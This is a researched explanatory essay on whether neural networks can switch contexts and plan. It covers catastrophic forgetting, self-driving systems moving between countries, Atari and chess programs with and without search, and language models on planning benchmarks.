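In the classic demonstration, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network seventeen sums that involve the number 1, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then taught it the sums that involve 2, and after a single round it could no longer answer the old ones properly. People forget too, but less drastically. In a 1959 experiment, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with different second words. After twenty rounds of the second list, they could still recall about half of the first list.

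The usual remedy was to keep mixing old examples with new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, pointed out that this means storing more and more data as the number of tasks grows. Their alternative, which they published five months after Rohrer's talk, protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. They called it elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

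*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + Σ (*λ*/2) × *F*_i × (*θ*_i − *θ*_A,i)²

Here *L*_B is the error on the new task, *θ*_i is the current value of weight *i*, and *θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. *F*_i estimates how much performance on task A would drop if that weight changed, and *λ* sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. In effect, a spring pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the springs are stiffest on the weights that task A depends on most.

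This solves the steering problem exactly. During the American training, changing *b* would have changed the output but changing *w* would not, so *b* gets a stiff spring and *w* gets none. The British training then leaves *b* at 1 and moves *w* to −2, which gives the right answer for both countries.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each new task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Restraining every weight equally preserved them better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next one. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who repeated the work in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly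 reduces forgetting and found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

A second experiment comes closer to context switching. A deep Q-network played ten Atari games one at a time in random order, returning to earlier ones. Each game could add at most 1 to the total score, with 1 representing human-level play. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, so the network never mastered more than one game at a time. With the new method it learned to play several. A separate program identified the current game, which nobody had told the network, by comparing recent screens with statistical models of the games seen so far. It added a new model when none fitted. Supplying the correct game label improved the total only modestly.

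By December 2016, a system built around a deep network could recognise its context and switch its behaviour to match. Recognising the context was easy in this test, because Atari games look very different from one another. The system also kept a few separate settings for each game, and it began protecting what it had learned about a game only after 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play at normal speed.

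### One set of weights, many tasks

Switching between tasks became common with language models, which do it without any change to their weights. A user can give a model the same paragraph three times and ask for a translation, then a summary, then a list of spelling mistakes. The instruction serves the same purpose as the input *c*. Attention computes its mixing weights from the whole text, including the instruction, so changing the instruction changes how the model processes the paragraph.

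Examples can also replace the instruction. A model will continue "3 → 6, 5 → 10, 7 →" with 14 and "3 → 9, 5 → 15, 7 →" with 21, because the examples before the 7 are different. This is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3. Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, using the same weights each time, got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with fifty.

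In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether language models could act against a habit. They gave the models examples with the labels reversed, so that glowing film reviews were marked "negative" and scathing ones "positive". Small models mostly ignored the examples and kept to the usual meanings, but the largest models followed the reversed labels much of the time. The ability to override a habit after a few examples therefore seems to have come with size, though additional training to follow instructions made models more likely to fall back on the usual meanings.

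### What a switch costs

People also have difficulty switching tasks. In 1995, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed volunteers pairs such as "G7". The volunteers had to decide either whether the letter was a vowel or whether the digit was odd, and the task changed on every second pair. They could predict each change from the pair's position on the screen. They were still roughly a fifth of a second slower straight after a change, and they made more mistakes. Giving them more time to prepare cut the delay by about half but never eliminated it.

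In language models, switching tasks leads to wrong answers rather than lost time. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) had models do one kind of task in a conversation and then gave them another. Many of the 15 switches they tried, across five datasets, significantly lowered performance. The earlier exchanges remain in the text the model processes, so they keep influencing its answers after they stop being relevant.

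In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce took tasks that 15 models could do well from a single complete instruction and released the same information in pieces over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models performed about 95% as well as they had originally, so the wording of the pieces explained little of the drop. The models tended to fill in missing requirements with guesses, answer too early and keep that answer even after the user supplied contradictory details.

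That pattern matters more for Rohrer's argument than the 39% does. The models did well when they had the whole context at once, but badly when they had to revise an early impression of it. A user can remedy this by opening a new conversation with a clean statement of the task, whereas Rogers and Monsell's volunteers could not clear their minds of the previous pair.

Both studies used models that are several generations old as of December 2026, and newer ones may lose much less. The results can be compared with human performance only loosely, because neither study tested human volunteers on the same conversations.

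### Moving a driving system between countries

Several companies now work on Rohrer's own example. They have taken systems that learned to drive on one side of the road to countries that use the other, and have published some figures.

The most useful figures come from Wayve, a London company whose driving system is a single large network trained on recorded driving. Wayve began testing in the United States in October 2024, and UKTN (2025) reported the results in March 2025. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company first ran the model without any American data, and it did noticeably worse than in Britain. Wayve collected 500 hours of American driving in eight weeks. Training on the first 100 hours made performance five times better, and the remaining 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result as approaching the British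 level.

Wayve uses its own measure of performance, so these multiples are hard to interpret. But if the 40-fold gain is measured from the first day and brought the model close to its British level, the model began in America at about a fortieth of its usual performance, well short of driving normally on the other side of the road. Besides driving on the right, it also had to learn four-way stops, right turns at red lights and short motorway slip roads.

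In Germany, the next country, the model did three times as well without local data as it had on its first day in America. EV Magazine attributes this to more varied training, but much of the improvement may simply be because Germans drive on the right, which the model had already learned to do in America. Japan was easier in the same way, because the Japanese drive on the left, as the British do. Wayve completed its first drives there on the first day, without maps, according to UKTN (2025). EVMagz reports that performance then doubled within a month, after Wayve added Japanese recordings that made up 1% of the training data.

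Tesla released its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025, the first wide release in countries that drive on the left, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Public Rollout of FSD (Supervised) in Australia and New Zealand* (2025). Maric's *Tesla launches Full Self Driving for right-hand drive markets* explains that Tesla needed new data for Australian signs, school zones and car parks, and for Melbourne's hook turns, in which a driver turns right from the left-hand lane. Engineers can in principle turn American recordings into left-hand driving by mirroring every picture, but this was not enough. Mirroring also reverses the writing on signs, and it cannot supply hook turns because no American recording contains one.

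The driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. In *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, Zheng (2026) and colleagues used the system every day on Queensland roads and found that it kept making certain mistakes. So Tesla has shown that its software can drive on the left under supervision, which is a lower standard than doing so unsupervised.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, aims for the higher standard. Its taxis carry passengers without drivers in 15 American cities. In December 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan... "Great Help for Super-Aged Society* reported that Waymo planned to prepare for Tokyo with tests on an American course laid out for left-hand traffic. In April 2025 it sent 25 cars with human drivers to map central areas of the city and collect data, according to Reuters'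 *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides* (2025). About a year of supervised autonomous driving followed. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* makes the planned opening conditional on permits and further testing.

Waymo has moved a little faster in London. It began driving its cars there manually in December 2025, and by April 2026 they were driving themselves with specialists behind the wheel, as Leggett (2026) reports in *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*. In between, Waymo tested the cars on a closed course, built a simulated London for training and drove the cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles, a distance that would take an average British motorist several years. The company had hoped to carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*,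 blames the delay on disputes within the city's transport authority and at City Hall as well as on technical problems.

By then Waymo's cars had been driving on the left in Tokyo for months, yet preparing for London took four months, which suggests that the side of the road is a small part of the work. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman, for example, that sirens sound slightly different in each city, and that steady and flashing lights on emergency vehicles mean different things in different places. A flashing light that calls for one response in Phoenix and another in London is the sort of case Rohrer had in mind.

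The boldest claim is from Nuro, an American company. Sriram (2026) reports that in March 2026 its cars began driving themselves on public roads in Tokyo, with safety operators on board, and that the company had used no Japanese driving data in training. If the claim is right, the cars did not need even a lesson as short as Rohrer's five minutes. Nuro had first tested them on a closed course in Las Vegas, in simulation, and in "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions but does not control the car.

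Some caution is warranted because, eleven months earlier, Nuro's *Going Global* (2025) had announced a trip to Japan to collect data that would improve its model, and Nuro's website described continuous training on newly gathered Japanese recordings. These statements are consistent with Sriram's report if Nuro left those recordings out of the training data for the version it ran in Tokyo. Even then, engineers who have studied Japanese roads for months can fix many problems without training the model on any recordings. Sriram's report also doesn't include any measure of how well the cars drove or how often the operators had to step in.

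### The five-minute lesson

Wayve's 500 hours are 6,000 times as long as Rohrer's five-minute lesson, though Wayve's model was switching countries in the opposite direction. British learners take about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice on average before they pass the test, so the model used more than seven times as much driving to change countries as a teenager uses to learn to drive from scratch. The teenager has also spent seventeen years learning to see and move, but the model already had plenty of driving experience.

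The human side of the comparison needs scrutiny too. Every day, tourists collect hire cars at airports and drive on the unfamiliar side of the road without a lesson. Most manage, but a fortnight without a serious crash is weak evidence of reliability, because such crashes are rare even among bad drivers. The typical mistake is to drift back to the old side, and motoring organisations warn that this is most likely on an empty road or when pulling out of a car park or petrol station. Drivers who know which country they are in can still make it, even after three weeks there. In August 2019, an American who had been in England for about that long left an air base in Northamptonshire on the wrong side of the road and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist.

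On 3 September 1967, the whole of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Crashes fell for a while and returned to their earlier level within about two years. People can evidently make the change overnight, but the Swedes had help from a long publicity campaign, new signs, lower speed limits and everybody else on the road doing the same thing.

A fair test would put foreign drivers and driving systems on the same unfamiliar roads and count how often a supervisor had to intervene in the first ten hours. Nobody seems to have run such a test. From what is known, people still need far less practice than Wayve's model did in 2025, but they are less dependable afterwards than Rohrer's example implies. Waymo's long preparation is not a fair comparison, because much of it went on proving that the cars were safe without a driver, which no country requires of tourists.

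### When nobody supplies the context

The evidence is better for context switching in the strict sense, where a system has already learned both ways of driving. In 2025 Wayve drove one model through 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it or writing code for particular regions. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) lists routes from Montana and rural Italy, where traffic keeps right, to the back streets of Yokohama, where it keeps left. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, put the total at more than 500 cities by early 2026.

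One fixed set of weights can therefore drive on either side of the road, which Rohrer said existing networks did not do. However, human supervisors sat in the cars, and Wayve did not report how often they took over. The model had also trained on recordings from London, California, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so neither side was new to it.

The country is also one of the easiest contexts to identify. It stays the same for the whole journey, and lane markings, signs and other cars all indicate it. An empty lane with no markings is harder for a system that relies on its camera, as it is for a tourist, but an engineer can give the car its location from a satellite receiver so that it doesn't have to infer the country.

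Other contexts come with no such signal. A person in the road who waves a car through a red light may be a police officer or a passer-by, and the car should go only if it is an officer. Waymo trains its cars to recognise officers and their hand signals. In unusual cases, such as an emergency scene that an officer has only just reached, the car can send a question to a remote operator, who decides whether the person has the authority to wave it through.

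## Can a network plan in games without a search program?

Planning means choosing a series of actions for what it leads to later. Staying on the correct side of the road doesn't require planning, because a driver who knows which side to use can make each decision as it comes. Rohrer's evidence that deep networks plan badly came from Atari games, and he attributed the planning in chess and Go to tree search.

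### How a deep Q-network learns

DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network in 2013 and published its main results in 2015. For every possible action *a* in a situation *s*, the network outputs *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total discounted reward if the player takes that action and plays well afterwards. The situation consists of the last four screens, so the input shows which way a ball is moving. The player takes the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*), apart from occasional random actions during training.

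The estimates improve by this rule:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward that the action brought, *s*′ is the situation it led to, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate for any action there. As before, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and *α* sets the size of each correction. (A real deep Q-network adjusts its weights to shrink the quantity in square brackets, because there are far too many screens to keep a separate number for each.)

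Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of a corridor three steps long, with *γ* at 0.99, *α* at 1 and every estimate starting at 0. The first time the player reaches the end, the estimate for the last step rises to 1. On the second trip the estimate for the middle step rises to 0.99, and on the third the estimate for the first step rises to about 0.98. The player can then walk straight to the reward by comparing estimates, without working out a route.

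A network without a search program can produce behaviour that looks planned. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall, the network learned to dig a tunnel up one side and send the ball through it. The ball then cleared the wall from behind.

### From Breakout to Montezuma's Revenge

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the original network's scores on 49 games beside those of random play and a professional human tester. In the last column here, random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%.

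| Game | Random | Human | Deep Q-network | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
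| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The network beat the tester in 23 of the 49 games. The biggest percentages can be misleading because at Video Pinball, for example, the tester barely did better than random play, so any lead looks very large. The network's actual score there was about two and a half times the tester's.

These games always started in nearly the same way. When the researchers started the network from 100 positions taken from a human professional's play, and let it play for longer, it beat the human in only 15 games. It was still far ahead at Breakout. So some of the high scores depended on familiar openings, which is a failure to generalise and has little to do with planning.

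Rohrer's pattern is real, but less consistent than he suggested. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge do require long series of actions before they give any points. But Ms. Pac-Man gives points almost constantly, and the network also played it badly.

### The first key

In Montezuma's Revenge an explorer collects keys in a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the route to the first reward, a key. The explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. No step before the key scores a point, so until the explorer reaches it, the update rule has no reward to pass back to earlier moves.

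The number of actions makes this worse. Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions and Breakout has 4, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). If a reward required ten exact choices in a row, random play would find it about once in a million tries with 4 actions (4^10) and about once in 3.6 trillion tries with 18 (18^10).

That calculation is too pessimistic for the real game, because many slightly different series of actions reach the key. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that a random player picks it up once every few hundred thousand steps. The deep Q-network still scored nothing after training for about 50 million steps, in which a random player would have found the key roughly a hundred times.

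Discounting is part of the explanation. The network used a *γ* of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away kept 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its value. Wasting a step lowers that value by only 1%, a difference that a rough estimate easily hides. Information about the reward also spreads back along the route one step at a time, as in the corridor, and the network replayed each stored moment only about eight times on average before discarding it.

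Tree search did no better on Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that a strong form of it, the same general kind that Go programs use, scores 0 because there are too many situations to try. So whatever networks lacked for this game, search programs lacked it too.

### Paying for novelty

A month before Rohrer spoke, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) had published one remedy in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. They rewarded the network for reaching unfamiliar screens. This intrinsic reward came from the training program rather than the game.

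The obvious way to measure familiarity is to count visits, but exact screens seldom recur. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used a second program that estimates how probable each screen is. If it gives a screen probability *ρ* before seeing it and *ρ*′ just afterwards, the screen's "pseudo-count" is

*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ*′) / (*ρ*′ − *ρ*)

If a screen's probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, its pseudo-count *N* is exactly 1, which is correct for a screen seen once in a hundred. The bonus was 0.05/√(*N* + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 for one with a count of 100. With this bonus the network learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run reliably scored 6,600 points.

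Burda and colleagues found a simpler measure of novelty. They set up one network with random weights that never changed and trained another to predict its outputs. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. Earlier programs that tried to predict the next screen tended to get stuck wherever the game was random. This method avoids that problem because the fixed network's outputs contain no randomness.

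The player trained with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average person and 2,497 for the same method without the bonus. Raising the discount factor on game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 helped a great deal. At 0.999, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 90% of its full value.

The player's remaining weakness is better evidence about planning than its score is. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so to reach it the player must save two keys by walking past two easier doors that would give points immediately. The player hardly ever did this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could not coordinate decisions over long periods.

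### Go-Explore and Agent57

Go-Explore has two phases. The first finds routes through the game without using a network. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them by restoring a saved copy of the game, and tries random actions from there. The second phase trains a network on the best routes so that it can follow them when the game varies slightly. The average score was 43,763, or 666,474 when the archive also recorded facts such as the current room and the keys held. The best run passed 18 million points.

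Restoring saved games is a large advantage that no human player has. *First return, then explore* (2020) includes a version in which a network has to play its way back to a saved point instead. The researchers had to repair the game software, which treated any score above a million as a heavy penalty. After the repair, Go-Explore comfortably beat the human record of 1.2 million.

*Agent57* (2020) describes the first program to beat DeepMind's human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. The program used novelty bonuses, a recurrent network to remember earlier screens, and a controller that learned during training how much to explore and how far ahead to count rewards. It did not use tree search. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged about 9,350, well below Go-Explore's score but twice the human average.

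So networks without search did eventually play the games that Rohrer called hopeless for them. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that this took as many as 90 billion frames of practice per game, and each game needed its own training. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the original deep Q-network used the same design for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. These programs learned long series of actions for a world that stayed the same, which is a narrower skill than planning for a situation they had never met.

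### Go with and without the tree

Rohrer was largely right about Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four months before the talk, and the paper about it has both ingredients in its title, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network gave each possible move a probability, having learned from the moves of strong players. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. Before each move, the search program went through these steps many thousands of times:

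1. It followed promising moves from the current position. A move's rating was its average result so far plus a bonus, which was larger for moves the policy network thought probable and shrank each time the search tried them.
2. At a position not yet in the tree, it ran the value network and also played the game out quickly with a much simpler program.
3. It averaged the two results and added them to the record of every move on the path.

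AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often. Its networks narrowed the search and evaluated the positions where it stopped, but hand-written code compared the possible lines of play.

With the search switched off, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program that played like a good amateur. DeepMind also rated different combinations of the program's parts on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The policy network alone was rated about 1,500, search with neither deep network about 1,450, and the full program on a single computer about 2,900. Either the network or the search alone would lose almost every game to the full program, so the planning can't be neatly attributed to one of them.

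The network soon accounted for more of the program's playing strength. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned only by playing itself. Search chose better moves than the network would have alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. Without search, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo, including search, that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero still did much better, reaching 5,185.

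### Searching in a learned model

A tree search requires a way to predict the result of each move. Programmers can supply the rules of Go, but nobody can write down rules that predict the result of every action in a kitchen. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned a substitute for such rules. One part of its network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action and predicts the next list and the reward. A third estimates from a list how good the situation is and which moves are best. The search uses these predictions to look ahead.

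MuZero is trained to predict reward, value and good moves, but not what the next screen will look like, so its model can leave out visual details that don't affect these predictions. It matched the best earlier programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and set a new record for median performance on Atari games. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where its model had no reward to predict and so could not guide the search.

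This weakens one part of the complaint about tree search. Programmers still wrote the search by hand, but the network learned what actions lead to during training.

### Grandmaster chess in a single step

The most direct challenge to Rohrer came from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, using about 15 billion examples. To play, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

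Playing against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the solutions, because only 1.33% of the starting positions had occurred in training.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which two other systems, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, played with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same ideas.

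| System | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The new transformer scored 2,299. Leela's better network has an expected score of only about 7% against Leela with search, so search still matters a lot between strong programs, even though a network alone can beat nearly all people.

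The transformer's rating against people may overstate its strength. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299, almost 600 points lower. The two ratings may not be comparable, because people tend to resign lost positions, and people and programs seldom play each other. But a chess master who studied the transformer's games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

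The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates were 100% for any forced checkmate, whether in three moves or five, so they gave the network no basis for choosing the quicker one. It could switch from one winning method to another between moves and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by letting Stockfish choose the move once all of the network's top five moves looked certain to win. In those endings, the network had excellent judgement of positions but no plan, and it relied on Stockfish's search to supply one.

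*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes the DeepMind work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The network does not search during a game, but search produced every number it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues would agree, and they add that the distillation is imperfect and that a larger network may not close the gap.

A newer Leela network may be stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes its policy network as playing at grandmaster level on its own, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. But that opponent was well below grandmaster level, and the network had learned from games played with search.

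### Future moves inside the network

A network that copies the results of search might use a huge collection of rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network to find out. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

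Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position in which the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced one square's numbers with those from the altered position. If the network's answer got much worse, that square's original numbers had held important information.

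One important square was where the player's *next* move would land after the opponent's reply. Interfering with the network's internal numbers for that square in the tenth of its 15 layers typically cut the probability of the right answer from, say, 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive square with no obvious role would lower it only to about 37%. A small program could also correctly identify the player's next move from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time.

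They also found part of the route the information takes. One attention unit often carries it from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. Deleting that link did more damage than deleting the unit's other 4,095 links together.

This is good evidence that the network sometimes represents a move, a reply and a further move before choosing. It doesn't show that the network does so in ordinary positions, because the puzzles were chosen for being difficult and for Leela's success on them. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) emphasizes failures, in which learned habits about which moves are usually good can override the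 look-ahead.

Either way, a fixed number of layers limits how far the network can look in one run. A search program can simply keep going.

### Does the search program count?

Discounting tree search conflicts with Rohrer's own rule against looking inside a system. There are two consistent ways out.

If a tester judges the whole system, AlphaGo planned very well in March 2016, and AI did not fall short at planning in board games when Rohrer gave his talk. By the same standard, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 without deep learning, also planned well.

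Or the tester can ask what the network contributes. This need not break the behavioural rule, since playing with the search switched off is also something an outsider can watch. It fits Rohrer's words better, because he asked for a general solution "using only deep neural networks". But the answer becomes a matter of degree, and it depends on whether help during training counts:

| System | Search while playing | Search during training |
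|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, Agent57 | No | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero, MuZero | Yes | Yes |
| Leela's network alone | No | Yes |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Only to finish won games | Yes, through Stockfish |

It would be odd to discount the networks' play because of their training, since a chess student who learns from a book of engine analysis gets full credit for the moves she later finds at the board. Still, every chess network in the table needed to learn from a search program to become that strong. For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a language model that had learned chess from text, at 1755, the level of a decent club player.

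A better reason for Rohrer to discount tree search is that it is narrow. AlphaGo's kind of search works only where someone can supply exact rules, which rules out everyday tasks such as planning a dinner. His own standard allows this objection, because an observer could see the limitation in the program's behaviour. The objection applies less to MuZero, which learns its own model of the game.

The choice between judging the whole system and judging only the network matters more when models use tools. Asked for a chess move, a language model with access to a computer could call Stockfish, or write a small search program and run it. Both are fine if the whole system counts, but if only the network does, calling Stockfish shows little more than an ability to pick the right tool. A search program that the model wrote for the task, however, is the network's own work, and removing it would be like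 testing an engineer without her drawings. A reasonable test would remove tools that people built for the particular task but let the model make its own. It would also let the model write out plans in words.

Researchers disagree about what to call these combinations. Gary Marcus has long described AlphaGo as a hybrid, and wrote in 2022 that neither classical tree search nor deep learning would have been enough for Go alone. DeepMind's ratings of the separate parts support him, and Harrigan's prediction of hybrid systems fits the same view. Ruoss and colleagues instead class AlphaZero and Leela as deep reinforcement learning, in which networks learn the judgement that engineers used to write by hand. They see large transformers as a general way to approximate algorithms, including search. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, grouped search and learning together in his 2019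 essay *The Bitter Lesson* as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and contrasted both with knowledge that people build in.

The two descriptions of AlphaGo agree on the games and the scores. On Marcus's description, AlphaGo is an example of how to fill the gap that Rohrer saw. On the other description, it is evidence that the gap was smaller than Rohrer thought.

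## Can language models make and carry out long plans?

Researchers now study planning mainly in language models because most everyday plans start from a description in words, such as a list of errands or a client's brief, rather than the exact rules and complete view of the board that a chess program has. A model may be good at making plans and bad at carrying them out, or the reverse. Puzzles whose solutions a program can check are a good test of making plans. To test how well models carry out plans, researchers use jobs that take people hours or weeks.

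### A problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem starts from a state, which is a list of everything currently true. Actions change the state, and each has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can happen. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a series of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal and meets every precondition along the way.

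The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves lettered blocks one at a time. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, which takes six actions:

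1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Working on one half of the goal at a time fails here. If the hand clears C away and puts A on B, it cannot move B onto C without taking A off again. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile. A planner must allow for the way the quickest route to either half blocks the other. Three blocks have only 13 arrangements, but ten have almost 59 million.

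### Attack, feast, succumb

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench to test whether language models can solve planning problems described in English. In 2023, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for about a third of its Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks. In a small study by the same group, 39 of 50 people solved the problem they received.

The group also made a version with different words. As *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains, Mystery Blocksworld renames the objects and relations but keeps the rules exactly the same. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "put down" becomes "succumb". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions. The language models of the time did not, as the group's results from September 2024 show:

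| Model | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Kambhampati concluded from the first three rows that these models recalled plans for similar problems rather than working plans out. This is a reasonable reading, because a careful person can follow rules without knowing what they describe, although new names would probably slow that person down too.

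The last row is for OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did far better, but it still depended on familiar words and small problems. Its success rate fell to 24% on problems with 6 to 20 blocks. In a test of 100 problems with no solution, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan that could not work for 54.

Newer models can solve nearly all the problems in PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of problems, two of them with disguised names. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but reached 100% on three of the four sets when it translated each problem into a formal planning language as part of a system built for such problems.

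### Hundreds of blocks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in a formal language and could not run code. A program checked every step of every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran the competition's winning planning programs for up to 30 minutes per problem.

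| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Every model that could solve any of the problems still solved fewer with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by only 6%. On four of the eight kinds of problem, its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle from the structure of the rules, so it might have been drawing on similar problems from its training. Recognising the puzzle seems to explain little of its success, though, because its total fell by seven both on those four kinds, from 104 to 97, and on the four it never recognised, from 141 to 134.

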